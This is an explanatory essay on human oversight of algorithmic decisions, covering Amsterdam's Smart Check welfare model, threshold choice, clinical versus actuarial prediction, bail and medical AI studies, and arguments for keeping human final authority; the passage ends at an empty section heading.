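# Human oversight of algorithmic decisions: objectivity, ambiguity and final authority

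## How an algorithm's output becomes a decision about a person

An algorithm here is any fixed procedure, run by a machine, that turns data about a case into a score, an answer or a recommendation. Algorithmic decision-making is the use of these outputs in deciding what happens to a person. Courts consult risk scores when deciding whether to release defendants, hospitals rank patients by urgency, employers use software to sort job applications, and benefits offices use models to pick out claims for investigation.

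The term "algorithm" covers some very simple tools. The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use when deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial, is a points table with nine factors and rounded weights. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, report that most risk tools now used in criminal justice appear to rely on old statistical methods of this kind, with machine learning still rare. The term also covers language models, which are trained on text and can read and write ordinary language. A manager may ask one to pick the most "qualified" applicant from a stack of CVs.

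Two questions recur in the debate about algorithmic systems. The first is whether algorithmic analysis makes decisions more objective and less ambiguous. The second is whether a person should keep final authority over what the machine recommends. Final authority here means the power to settle a case without anyone else having to approve the result before it takes effect. Both questions are hard to discuss without knowing where in the process people make the decision. They usually make it at several points, some of them long before anyone submits an application.

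### From a goal to a flag

The process begins when someone chooses what to predict. Computers can seldom work directly on an organisation's goals, so staff have to translate them. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) drew on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team and found that people negotiate this translation as they go, rarely with ethical questions in mind. They give the example of an employer who wants "good" sales staff, by which he means personable ones. Because personableness is hard to measure, he settles for predicted sales figures, which he can monitor but which are a different target from the one he started with.

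Then somebody picks the data, which again often stands in for something else. Developers of policing and court tools often use arrests to measure crime, although arrest records give a racially biased picture of it. A model that learns from these records will reproduce their errors. Passi and Barocas point out that its makers will probably test it on records with the same errors, so the test results can look good even when the predictions are wrong, and nobody can tell when this happens.

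Amsterdam's Smart Check welfare system shows the whole chain in one real case, because the city released its code and documents to journalists. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports what the newsroom Lighthouse Reports found. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and reject a larger share of those it investigated. The model predicted "investigation worthiness", meaning whether an application deserved a closer look. It was trained on past investigations, and the city admitted that their labels were open to subjective interpretation. More than half the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas staff had been flagging only about 7 percent of beneficiaries.

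The developers fitted a model to these files, using a computer to find the weighting of the available information that best reproduced the labels. Smart Check used 15 features, covering income, assets, housing and earlier benefits, among other things. It gave each application a number, called a score. The city then set the threshold, the score above which a case gets different treatment, at 0.56. In a trial run without consequences for applicants, people with non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with Western nationality to be wrongly flagged, and the developers reweighted the training data to correct for this.

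People decided what happened to a flagged application. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official Dutch entry on the system, one enforcement employee checked whether the application really deserved investigation, another investigated it, and an employee from a different department made the final decision on the benefit. The entry states that there was "no automated decision-making". This describes the final decision fairly, but is less fair as a description of the first sorting, which staff had previously done and the model took over entirely during the live pilot in 2023.

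During the pilot, investigations mostly increased, the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men. The city shelved the system that November. Lighthouse Reports attributes some of these problems, but not the new bias, to a threshold that was too low.

### Where to put the threshold

In an invented example, a benefits office has 1,000 claims, 50 of which contain an overpayment. Its model scores every claim, and the office is choosing between two thresholds for flagging them. A false positive is a claim wrongly flagged, and a false negative is one wrongly missed. The last column shows the results if the office switches the model off and flags nothing.

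| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold | Flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Rightly flagged | 40 | 25 | 0 |
| False positives | 60 | 15 | 0 |
| False negatives | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| Rightly left alone | 890 | 935 | 950 |
| Total errors | 70 | 40 | 50 |

The stricter threshold produces the fewest errors, but a low error count is not enough to justify choosing it. Flagging nothing would classify 95 percent of claims correctly, compared with 93 percent for the looser threshold, but it would catch nobody. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn that when an outcome is rare, a model that never predicts it will look very accurate.

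Adding up errors treats them all as equally bad, but the best threshold depends on how bad each kind is. Moving from the stricter threshold to the looser one catches 15 more overpayments and wrongly flags 45 more claimants, which is three extra wrong flags for each extra catch. The looser threshold is therefore better only if missing an overpayment is more than three times as bad as putting an innocent claimant under investigation. If it is less than 0.6 times as bad, the office should flag nobody, because the 15 wrong flags under the stricter threshold outweigh its 25 catches. Between those two values, the stricter threshold is the best choice.

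The ratio cannot be worked out from the table. In Amsterdam an investigator could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting and visit the home, and someone who has been through that may consider a wrong flag more serious than a finance director would. Missed overpayments hurt people too, and one of the city's stated aims was to spare residents the debts that follow when they receive money they were not entitled to. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold "a normative rather than an empirical matter", and the arithmetic supports this. An office might avoid the argument by flagging as many claims as its investigators can handle, but then whoever set the staffing budget has unintentionally chosen the ratio.

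The example also unrealistically assumes that somebody knows which 50 claims contain overpayments. A real office learns this mainly for the claims it investigates, so it can count its false positives fairly well but can hardly count its false negatives.

### Four ways for a case to be unclear

People who hope that a score will make decisions clearer may want different things. Sometimes the office lacks a fact, such as whether the claimant had a job in March, which a payroll record would show. Daft and Lengel (1986), in *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, call this lack of information uncertainty. They contrast it with equivocality, where people interpret the same situation in conflicting ways and new data may resolve nothing or even add to the confusion.

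The wording of a rule can also make a case unclear. Suppose the benefit is lower for anyone who "lives with a partner", and the claimant's boyfriend stays four nights a week. The office may know every relevant fact and still not know whether the lower rate applies. Legal theorists have argued over such a rule since 1958, when H.L.A. Hart and Lon Fuller debated an imaginary ban on vehicles in a park. Hart held that a rule has a core of clear applications and a surrounding penumbra of uncertain ones, while Fuller denied that a rule's wording could settle any case by itself (Schauer, 2008, *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*).

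*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes between words with several meanings and words whose meaning has no clear boundary. "Tall" has one meaning, but no particular height makes a person tall. "Harmful" has both problems. It can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, among other things, and people who agree to talk about emotional harm may still disagree about which cases count.

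Conflicting values also make questions unclear. Daft and Lengel mention managers from engineering, marketing and production who disagree about what their company should aim for, a dispute that no outside data will resolve. The threshold in the benefits office raises the same sort of dispute. Strictly speaking, a question is ambiguous when it has more than one defensible answer because a term is unclear or values conflict, not when the only thing missing is a payroll record.

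Lastly, there is noise, the unwanted variation between decisions that should be the same. For example, two caseworkers may read the same file, and only one decides to investigate. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the strategy scholar Olivier Sibony describe an investment firm that asked its analysts to value a company using identical data. Any two analysts' valuations differed by 44 percent on average. Kahneman distinguishes noise from bias, which is consistent error in one direction. A fixed formula has no noise, because the same data always yield the same score, but it may well be biased, and it then applies that bias to everyone. Whether a score can help with vague terms or conflicting values is disputed.

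### Who decides, on paper and in practice

An office that has a working model still has to settle what its staff do with the output. There are roughly five arrangements:

- The machine advises. A caseworker sees the score along with the rest of the file and decides as she thinks right.
- A person approves each case. The machine proposes an outcome, such as stopping a payment, and nothing happens until somebody signs.
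- A person monitors. Outcomes take effect on their own while an operator watches, with the power to stop a single case or the whole system.
- The machine decides and a person hears appeals. A claimant who objects reaches a human being; one who does not object never will.
- The machine decides alone.

A person has final authority when the algorithm only advises her or when she must approve each result. She does not have it when she monitors the system or hears appeals, because results take effect without her, although she may be able to undo them afterwards. Real systems mix these arrangements. In Amsterdam, several people handled each flagged application, while an unflagged one went to enforcement staff only if a caseworker chose to send it there.

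The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, also distinguishes people who work with a system's recommendations from operators who can intervene in how it runs. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) describes intervention as overriding, suspending or disregarding an output. The checklist's questions also cover whether operators can halt the entire system without fear of reprisal, and whether the people affected have a usable way to appeal.

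An override is a human decision that departs from the machine's recommendation. It can make the decision better or worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that a judge may notice things absent from the data, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, but that fatigue and the defendant's demeanour, which may reveal very little, also affect her judgment.

The right to override is worth only as much as the capacity to use it. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. In their model a subordinate proposes projects to a superior, who may always overrule him. Finding out which projects are any good takes effort, and she succeeds only with probability *E*. When she succeeds, she picks the project she likes best, which is worth *B* to her. When she fails,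 her best course is to approve whatever he suggests, since a blind choice of her own could easily be worse. He is informed with probability *e*, and his favourite project is worth on average a fraction *α* of *B* to her. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can therefore expect:

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

The second part of the sum comes from decisions that the superior has the formal right to make but her subordinate effectively makes. When she is uninformed, she rubber-stamps his recommendation because she does better that way, not because she is lazy. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency both make her more likely to do this.

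A caseworker using a scoring model is like the superior, and the model is like the subordinate. If she has time to study only one file in ten and signs the rest as proposed, the model has real authority over nine files in ten, even though she signs them all. The analogy is loose, because Aghion and Tirole had in mind employees with careers and private interests, which a model lacks. Still, *α* corresponds naturally to how closely the chosen target matches what the office wants, as in the earlier example of the employer and his sales figures.

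Something similar may have happened in Durham, in the north of England, where police in 2017 began using a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that officers kept the final decision but often followed the tool. The officers may have thought the tool was right, so their agreement alone is weak evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even against contrary evidence. The EDPS argues that when an operator accepts a result mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated.

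People also err in the opposite direction. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave that name to the habit of choosing a human forecaster over a statistical formula that predicts better. They found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake, and that they avoid the algorithm even when they have seen it outperform the person. More broadly, the term means the tendency to reject advice from a machine that one would accept from a person.

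### Four positions

There are four views on who should have the final say. Some people think the algorithm should usually decide because it is free of noise. Sunstein (2022) adds in *Governing by Algorithm* that algorithms can counteract or even eliminate cognitive biases, although he accepts that they can also encode discrimination. Others think a person must make the final decision whenever it seriously affects someone's life, however good the predictions are. Sceptics of both views reply that human sign-off gives false assurance, since the person responsible often lacks the time, knowledge or power to disagree. A fourth group would divide authority by type of case, with the algorithm deciding the kinds it handles reliably and people deciding those that depend on contested terms or values.

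## The view that the algorithm should usually decide

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men whom Illinois had released on parole. He listed 21 facts about each man, such as his age, his offence and whether he had ever held a job, and counted how many were favourable. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Accounts differ on exactly how well prison psychiatrists predicted the same outcomes, but overall they did no better than the count. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) adds that the psychiatrists left many cases undecided, while the count covered every man.

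People who think the algorithm should usually decide start from studies that compare experts' predictions with those of formulas. The psychologist Paul Meehl collected such studies in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He deliberately limited his question to cases where an expert and a formula have the same facts about a person and only a few outcomes are possible, and asked which predicts the outcome more accurately. The expert thinks the case over, while the formula relies on how similar cases turned out. About 20 studies had compared the two by then, and Grove and Meehl report that the formula did at least as well as the expert in every one.

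The experts often had more information than the formulas. In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted the grades of new college students after reading an eight-page form and several test results and then interviewing each student. A formula that used only two numbers, the student's high school record and an aptitude test score, did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men.

The largest count, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The formula was clearly more accurate in 63 of them, the expert was clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly level in 65. A difference counted as clear if it was at least about as large as the difference between being right 60 percent and 50 percent of the time. The eight studies that favoured the expert had no obvious feature in common, and Grove and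 Meehl add that experience and professional training made almost no difference to how well experts did against the formula.

Nearly half of these studies were ties. Grove and Meehl count a tie in the formula's favour because formulas are usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But they also mention a commercial service that charged $30 to interpret a personality test. Most clinicians they had observed could do this in 10 to 40 minutes, which at $30 an hour would cost only $5 to $20. The studies are stronger evidence that switching to a formula seldom reduces accuracy than that it usually brings a large gain.

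### Why a crude formula can beat an expert

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, explained the results by arguing that people are good at knowing which facts matter and whether each one makes the outcome more or less likely, but bad at combining those facts. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and rated the overall severity of each case. The ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

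A formula that imitates a person's judgments usually predicts outcomes better than the person does. This is surprising because the formula is fitted only to the judgments, never to the outcomes. To build one, a researcher takes someone's past judgments and finds the weights that best reproduce them. Dawes compared several such formulas by their correlation with actual outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

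| Prediction | Human judges | Formula imitating them | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

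The formula can beat the person it imitates because it is consistent. Suppose her judgments consist of a steady policy plus random variation caused by tiredness or the order in which she read the files. If *s* is the share of the variation in her judgments that comes from the steady policy, then

accuracy of the judge = accuracy of the formula × √*s*

If *s* is 0.64 and the formula's correlation with the outcome is 0.50, the judge's correlation is only 0.40. The equation holds only if the rest of the variation in her judgments is random. If some of it reflects facts that she noticed and the formula lacks, removing it may do harm.

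Consistency cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the formulas with random weights did about as well as the imitations. People had supplied only the choice of facts and the direction in which each one counted. Dawes concluded that the exact weights hardly matter as long as the directions are right. Equal weights beat the fitted ones in three of the four rows, since weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect accidents of that sample. He put the minimum for fitting weights at 15 to 20 past cases per fact.

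The table is weaker evidence against experts than it looks, because the judges in the two middle rows were graduate students and the admissions committee's 0.19 in the last row comes from only 23 people. The clinical psychologists in the first row were professionals, and the gap between them and the equal-weights formula was small. Even so, only 5 of the 29 beat that formula, and none beat the fitted one.

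Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein turned the point about consistency into a general argument in their 2021 book *Noise*. For judgments of a quantity, they use a standard equation:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose many caseworkers estimate the overpayment in the same file. Their estimates are €300 too high on average, with a standard deviation of €400, so their average squared error is 90,000 + 160,000 = 250,000. A formula that is always €300 too high has no noise, so its squared error is 90,000. But a formula that is always €500 too high has a squared error of 250,000, no better than the caseworkers. Removing noise therefore improves decisions only if it does not add too much bias. Kahneman and his co-authors do not want machines to take over most judgments, and much of their book is about how to make people more consistent.

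### The broken leg

Meehl supplied the best-known example of when to override a formula. A Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays, so a formula predicts that he will go this Friday, but he has just broken his leg. Meehl agreed that anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. He accepted that clinicians might notice unusual facts that no table contained, but he insisted that someone check how often they were right when they said a case was different. "Always the actuary will have the final word," he wrote. If the clinicians were right less often than the table, their feeling of certainty should count for nothing.

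A model in Manski and Sheshinski (2023), *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, makes it possible to work out how good such a clinician has to be. Imagine a group of patients whose records look the same, and a rule that gives all of them treatment A. For a share *s* of them, treatment B would actually be better, by an amount *g*. For the others B would be worse, by an amount *l*. A doctor who can see more than the record picks the better treatment with probability *q*, which for simplicity is the same for both kinds of patient. Letting her choose beats the rule if

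*s* × *q* × *g* > (1 − *s*) × (1 − *q*) × *l*

The left side is what she gains by spotting real exceptions, and the right side is what she loses by seeing exceptions that are not there. If one patient in ten is an exception and the two mistakes are equally serious, she has to be right more than 90 percent of the time. If one in a hundred is, she has to be right more than 99 percent of the time. A doctor can avoid this requirement by overriding only when she is nearly certain. She will then miss some broken legs, but if they are rare this does little harm, whereas imagining them in ordinary patients does a lot.

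Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who can override a formula do so too often, and that their wrong changes outnumber their right ones. They thought clinicians who overrode it less often might beat the formula, but said nobody had tested this properly. A broken leg is a good reason to override a formula's prediction that someone will go to the cinema, because the injury is easy to verify and its effect is obvious. Most supposed exceptions are more like a parole officer's impression that a prisoner is sincere, which is hard to check and may predict very little.

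Experience does not necessarily correct the habit. Dawes notes that people remember striking exceptions, such as a student with a poor test score who later earned a doctorate, and forget the many cases in which the formula was right. Some predictions are also self-fulfilling. A waiter who expects a bad tip may give worse service and then get a bad tip, which seems to him to confirm his judgment. Dawes proposed that clinicians write down their predictions in advance and count how many turn out to be right.

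### Algorithms against real judges

The lawyers Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai make a related argument about government in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022). Critics often cite the fact that an algorithm is biased, opaque or sometimes wrong as a reason to leave the decision to people. Coglianese and Lai reply that officials have the same faults and also get tired, so the algorithm should be compared with the officials who would actually make the decision, not with an ideal official. This standard is fair, but the algorithm must also be judged as an office would really run it, with old data and overworked staff.

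The best-known attempt at such a comparison is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues. They used records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges there decided whether each defendant would wait for trial at home or in jail, and state law required them to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. The researchers trained a machine learning model on the age, current charge and criminal record of defendants whom judges had released, then tested it on other defendants.

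They then simulated what would happen if the courts jailed the defendants with the highest predicted risk. The courts could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7 percent while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. The judges had released nearly half of the 1 percent of defendants whom the model ranked as riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear. The researchers also found that a version of the rule could reduce both failures to appear and racial disparities in jailing.

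These figures are uncertain because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The model can be used to match a jailed man with similar defendants who were released and came back to court. But the judge may have seen him threaten to flee, or noticed that nobody in the courtroom would vouch for him. If judges often have such good reasons, the people they jail are riskier than their records suggest, and releasing them would go worse than the simulation predicts.

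Kleinberg and colleagues found a partial way round this. The courts assigned cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others. The researchers started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, because their behaviour after release was known. They then used the model to choose which of these defendants to jail until the release rate matched that of a stricter judge. This let them compare the model with the stricter judges without guessing how anyone would have behaved, and the model did better.

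This is good evidence that the model is better at choosing whom else to jail. It is much weaker evidence about which jailed defendants would be safe to release, because even lenient judges jailed some people, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved if released. The 41.9 percent figure therefore depends more heavily on the assumption that jailed and released defendants with similar records would behave alike. It also assumes that courts follow the model's ranking, although judges can usually disregard a risk score.

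### What the averages leave out

Recht accepts the evidence for formulas but thinks the contest is rigged. His argument begins by grouping people whose records are identical. Let *q* be the share of a group who go on to reoffend, and let *S*(*p*, 1) and *S*(*p*, 0) be the penalties for giving the forecast *p* to someone who does and someone who does not. If everyone in the group gets the same forecast, the average penalty is

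*q* × *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) × *S*(*p*, 0)

Once someone has chosen the penalties, the best forecast depends only on *q*. If the penalty is the squared distance between forecast and outcome, the best forecast is *q* itself. For example, if 30 of 100 prisoners with the same record reoffend, the best forecast for each of them is 30 percent. Counting past cases is an obvious way to estimate this number, so we should expect a method built on averages to do best when methods are judged by their average performance. Recht calls this "metrical determinism".

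The proof shows that the best possible use of a given record is a rule, but an actual formula has to estimate *q* from old cases, and the estimate can go out of date. Recht notes that medical risk scores may stay unchanged for decades although they lose their value within years. The proof also does not cover an expert who knows something outside the record. In most of the studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed, the expert did know more, but still rarely predicted better than the formula. That was a discovery about people, and the choice of measure does not explain it.

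Recht also objects that a person cares about her own case, not the average. Grove and Meehl answered the same objection by noting that a patient considering an operation wants to know how often it works and how many people die of it, and would be alarmed if her surgeon refused to say because she was unique. They are right that averages help predict a single case. Recht's stronger point is that doctors and judges often consider benefits that the measure leaves out, and a formula's better average on that measure cannot show that those benefits were unimportant.

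The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, gives a general formula for the choice that the benefits office faced, where the best threshold depended on how bad each kind of error was. Suppose a treatment does not change the chance that a patient will develop a disease but makes it less severe. Let *h* be the harm of treating someone who would have stayed healthy, and *b* the benefit of treating someone who falls ill. Treatment is then the better choice if the probability of illness is above

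*h* / (*h* + *b*)

Manski and Sheshinski describe an American guideline that recommends routine checks for women whose five-year risk of breast cancer is below 1.7 percent and more aggressive care, such as more frequent mammograms, for women above it. Under Manski's formula, a threshold of 1.7 percent makes sense only if the benefit of more aggressive care to a woman who develops cancer is about 58 times the harm to one who does not. A woman who thinks the benefit is only 20 times the harm should have a threshold of 4.8 percent. If her risk is 3 percent, the guideline recommends more aggressive care, while her own threshold favors routine checks, even though both rely on the same prediction. A more accurate formula will not settle which threshold to use, and it changes the decision only when it moves a patient's predicted risk across the threshold.

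None of this is evidence that doctors' intuition predicts the illness itself better than formulas do. But the studies from Burgess to Grove did not test who is best at choosing *h* and *b*.

### Doctors as a drag on medical AI

In August 2026, JAMA published a more radical case for algorithms in medicine, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that language models already rival or outperform doctors at five kinds of mental work: getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines, and managing chronic disease. Once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, they say, a doctor who checks its work is likely to make the results worse. Their reason is that she will sometimes replace a right answer with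 a wrong one, which is also the mistake of Meehl's clinicians who saw too many broken legs.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the evidence that supporters of this view cite. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists working on 302 of these cases did so 15.9 percent of the time. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system was correct about four times as often as doctors, at lower cost. But those doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. By Coglianese and Lai's standard this is the wrong comparison, since doctors in practice can look things up.

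A 2023 randomised trial in patients with type 2 diabetes is more convincing, though it tested a much narrower task. Patients who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those whose doctors adjusted it. The trial measured outcomes in real patients, whereas most comparisons of doctors and AI use written or simulated cases. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) cautions that such cases do not establish safety or effectiveness in real care. Emanuel and his co-authors concede that most of their evidence has this weakness. Two of them also have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

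The American Medical Association insists that doctors must stay involved. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. Many people would not, but their reluctance doesn't show who diagnoses chest pain more accurately. Emanuel and his co-authors limit their claim to mental work and leave surgery and other physical procedures to people. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030.

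## The view that a person must have the final say

Someone can accept all the evidence in favour of formulas and still think that a person should make the final decision. On this view, officials owe the people they judge something besides an accurate result, and a machine cannot provide it. Some of the main arguments for this view imply that a person must make every decision, while others imply only that a person must hear appeals.

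An invented case helps to tell them apart. Anna receives a benefit for people on low incomes. A housebound neighbour pays €300 into her account every month, and she spends all of it on his groceries and medicine. The office's model treats regular deposits as a sign of undeclared income, and its data doesn't record whose money it is. Anna's claim scores above the threshold, and her benefit stops.

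### Judgment and calculation

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the chatbot ELIZA in 1966 and was alarmed when users believed it was intelligent. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that people should keep some tasks from computers, however well computers perform them. SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary of the book, describes his distinction between deciding, a kind of computation, and choosing, which takes judgment and draws on things like emotion. Weizenbaum accepted that computers could make legal and psychiatric decisions and would sometimes get them right. He objected that they would make them "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept", a passage Berry (2024) quotes in *Judging Computation*.

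A decision can be objectionable even when it is correct. A judge who convicts by tossing a coin wrongs the defendant even if he is guilty, because the verdict had nothing to do with his guilt. But a risk score does depend on evidence, so Weizenbaum needed a further argument.

Weizenbaum gave two reasons in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), a reply to the AI pioneer who had reviewed his book harshly. First, he saw no limit to how intelligent a computer could become, but he thought it would learn about the world so differently from a person that its intelligence would remain alien to some human affairs. Second, he feared that patients treated by a computer would learn to regard themselves as mere objects. McCarthy saw nothing wrong with computer psychotherapy if it cured patients, but Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy "cures" some disorders too.

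Today's language models learn from human writing, which makes them less alien than Weizenbaum expected, although they have no first-hand experience of human problems such as being short of money. His fear about patients is a psychological claim, and some evidence is against it. The law professor Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot with one to two million users, some of whom found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged.

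If Weizenbaum was right, a person must make every decision that calls for wisdom. Having a person hear appeals would not be enough, because the benefits office would still be giving the machine a task it should not have. He could let a computer calculate Anna's payment once somebody had decided that the neighbour's money was not hers. But his principle does little to help the office tell which of its thousands of claims call for wisdom and which need only arithmetic.

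### Individual justice

A model assesses Anna by comparing her with earlier claimants who had similar deposits. If the office added a field for money held on someone else's behalf, the model would compare her with fewer, more similar claimants, but it would still judge her by what other people had done. *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) uses the term individual justice for the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them, and argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve it. *The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) makes a similar complaint about courts. It argues that the law's picture of a person has traditionally been credible because it was based on careful study of that person, whereas a predictive algorithm draws its authority from patterns in a population.

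Huq replies that people generalise too. A caseworker who believes Anna's story is relying on her experience of how honest claimants behave. Governments also require seat belts and vaccinations because of population statistics, and few people feel wronged by that.

But he does see a difference between predicting what someone will do and establishing what she did. A laptop's screensaver, for example, might be blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. Both are right, but if the screen had been red, the friend would have noticed and the owner would still have believed it was blue.

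The office is in the owner's position. In the earlier example, 25 of the 40 claims above the stricter threshold contained an overpayment. That is a good reason to look at Anna's bank statements but a poor one to stop her benefit, because her score would have been the same if she had spent the money on herself. Huq thinks the distinction matters mostly for deterrence, since a penalty that does not depend on what people did gives them no reason to behave well. He adds that deterrence is the state's concern, so the individual has no complaint. This seems hasty, because Anna has her own interest in penalties that depend on her conduct. If they don't, she cannot avoid them by being honest.

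Taken strictly, individual justice requires a person to assess every case, since otherwise no person would ever assess the case of a claimant who doesn't appeal. A more modest version would let the machine approve claims but require a person to examine the evidence before the office refuses or penalises anyone. As Binns acknowledges, individual justice has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, and under either version officials may apply their judgment unevenly. For example, one caseworker may believe Anna while a colleague who hears the same story does not.

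### A judge who could be in the dock

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that those who judge others should be able to face judgment themselves. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror can look at the defendant and think "there but for the grace of God go I", and this makes the verdict a form of self-rule, in which citizens govern one another. They would accept robot judges once there are robot defendants. In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez add that this reason for human judgment would still hold even if machines became better than people by every utilitarian standard.

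The role-reversibility argument suits juries better than benefits offices. Jurors come from the same public as defendants, whereas a senior official may never come close to needing Anna's benefit. If role-reversibility matters because it makes judges careful, it matters only when they imagine themselves in the other person's place. A caseworker with 60 files on her desk may not do that, and other safeguards might make her just as careful. If it matters because citizens should rule themselves, the caseworker's state of mind is less important, but the argument then seems much stronger for sending someone to prison than for checking a deposit. Where the argument applies, it requires a person at every decision, because a jury that heard only appeals would leave a machine to convict everyone who did not appeal.

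Henderson and Brennan-Marquez also connect role-reversibility with mercy, which they consider essential to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. Whether Anna needs mercy depends on how the law defines income. If income means only money that she is free to spend, she has a good legal defence. If it includes every regular deposit, she can only ask somebody to make an exception. A programmer could write an exception for people who shop for their neighbours, but that would only make the rule more lenient, and the next claimant would have circumstances it didn't cover.

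Huq objects that mercy is discretionary, so nobody can have a right to a human decision in order to receive it. Anna cannot demand mercy, as he says, but she can reasonably want to live under a system in which someone has the power to grant it, just as prisoners with no right to a pardon are better off in a country where someone can pardon them. Such a system requires only an appeal to an official, who can show mercy after a machine has applied the rule.

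### Reasons, and a chance to answer them

Another argument is that anyone who stops Anna's benefit owes her an explanation, and that her reply must be able to change the result. Huq traces this idea to legal theorists such as Frederick Schauer and Frank Michelman. Schauer saw giving reasons as a way to show respect and open a conversation. Michelman valued telling people why an official was treating them badly and giving them a part in the decision.

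Software can already explain decisions, often by telling people what would have to change for them to get a different result. Anna's explanation might be that her benefit would have continued if the deposits had stopped. This is true, but it amounts to advice to stop buying her neighbour's groceries, and it gives her no way to argue that the money was never her income. Ji (2026) notes in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on such explanations usually takes the target for granted. He also thinks debates about human oversight concentrate too much on the professional who uses the system. He argues that it matters more whether the person subject to the decision can "understand, question, and reshape" it.

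Ji is mainly interested in large life choices, such as careers, but his point applies to Anna too. A conscientious caseworker could study her score, check it against her bank statements and approve the stop without speaking to her. Even with a person making every decision, Anna would have had no chance to mention the neighbour.

Anna's claim to reasons therefore requires an appeal, preferably before her benefit stops, to someone with the power to change the result. Whether this has to be a human being is less clear. A language model can read Anna's letter and take the neighbour into account, which may be enough if the purpose of a hearing is to collect missing facts. Those who insist on a person have to argue that people owe each other reasons as members of the same society, and that a program that changes its output after reading her letter has not answered her in the relevant sense. Many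 people find this convincing, but it is hard to prove to someone who doesn't.

### Huq's case for better machines

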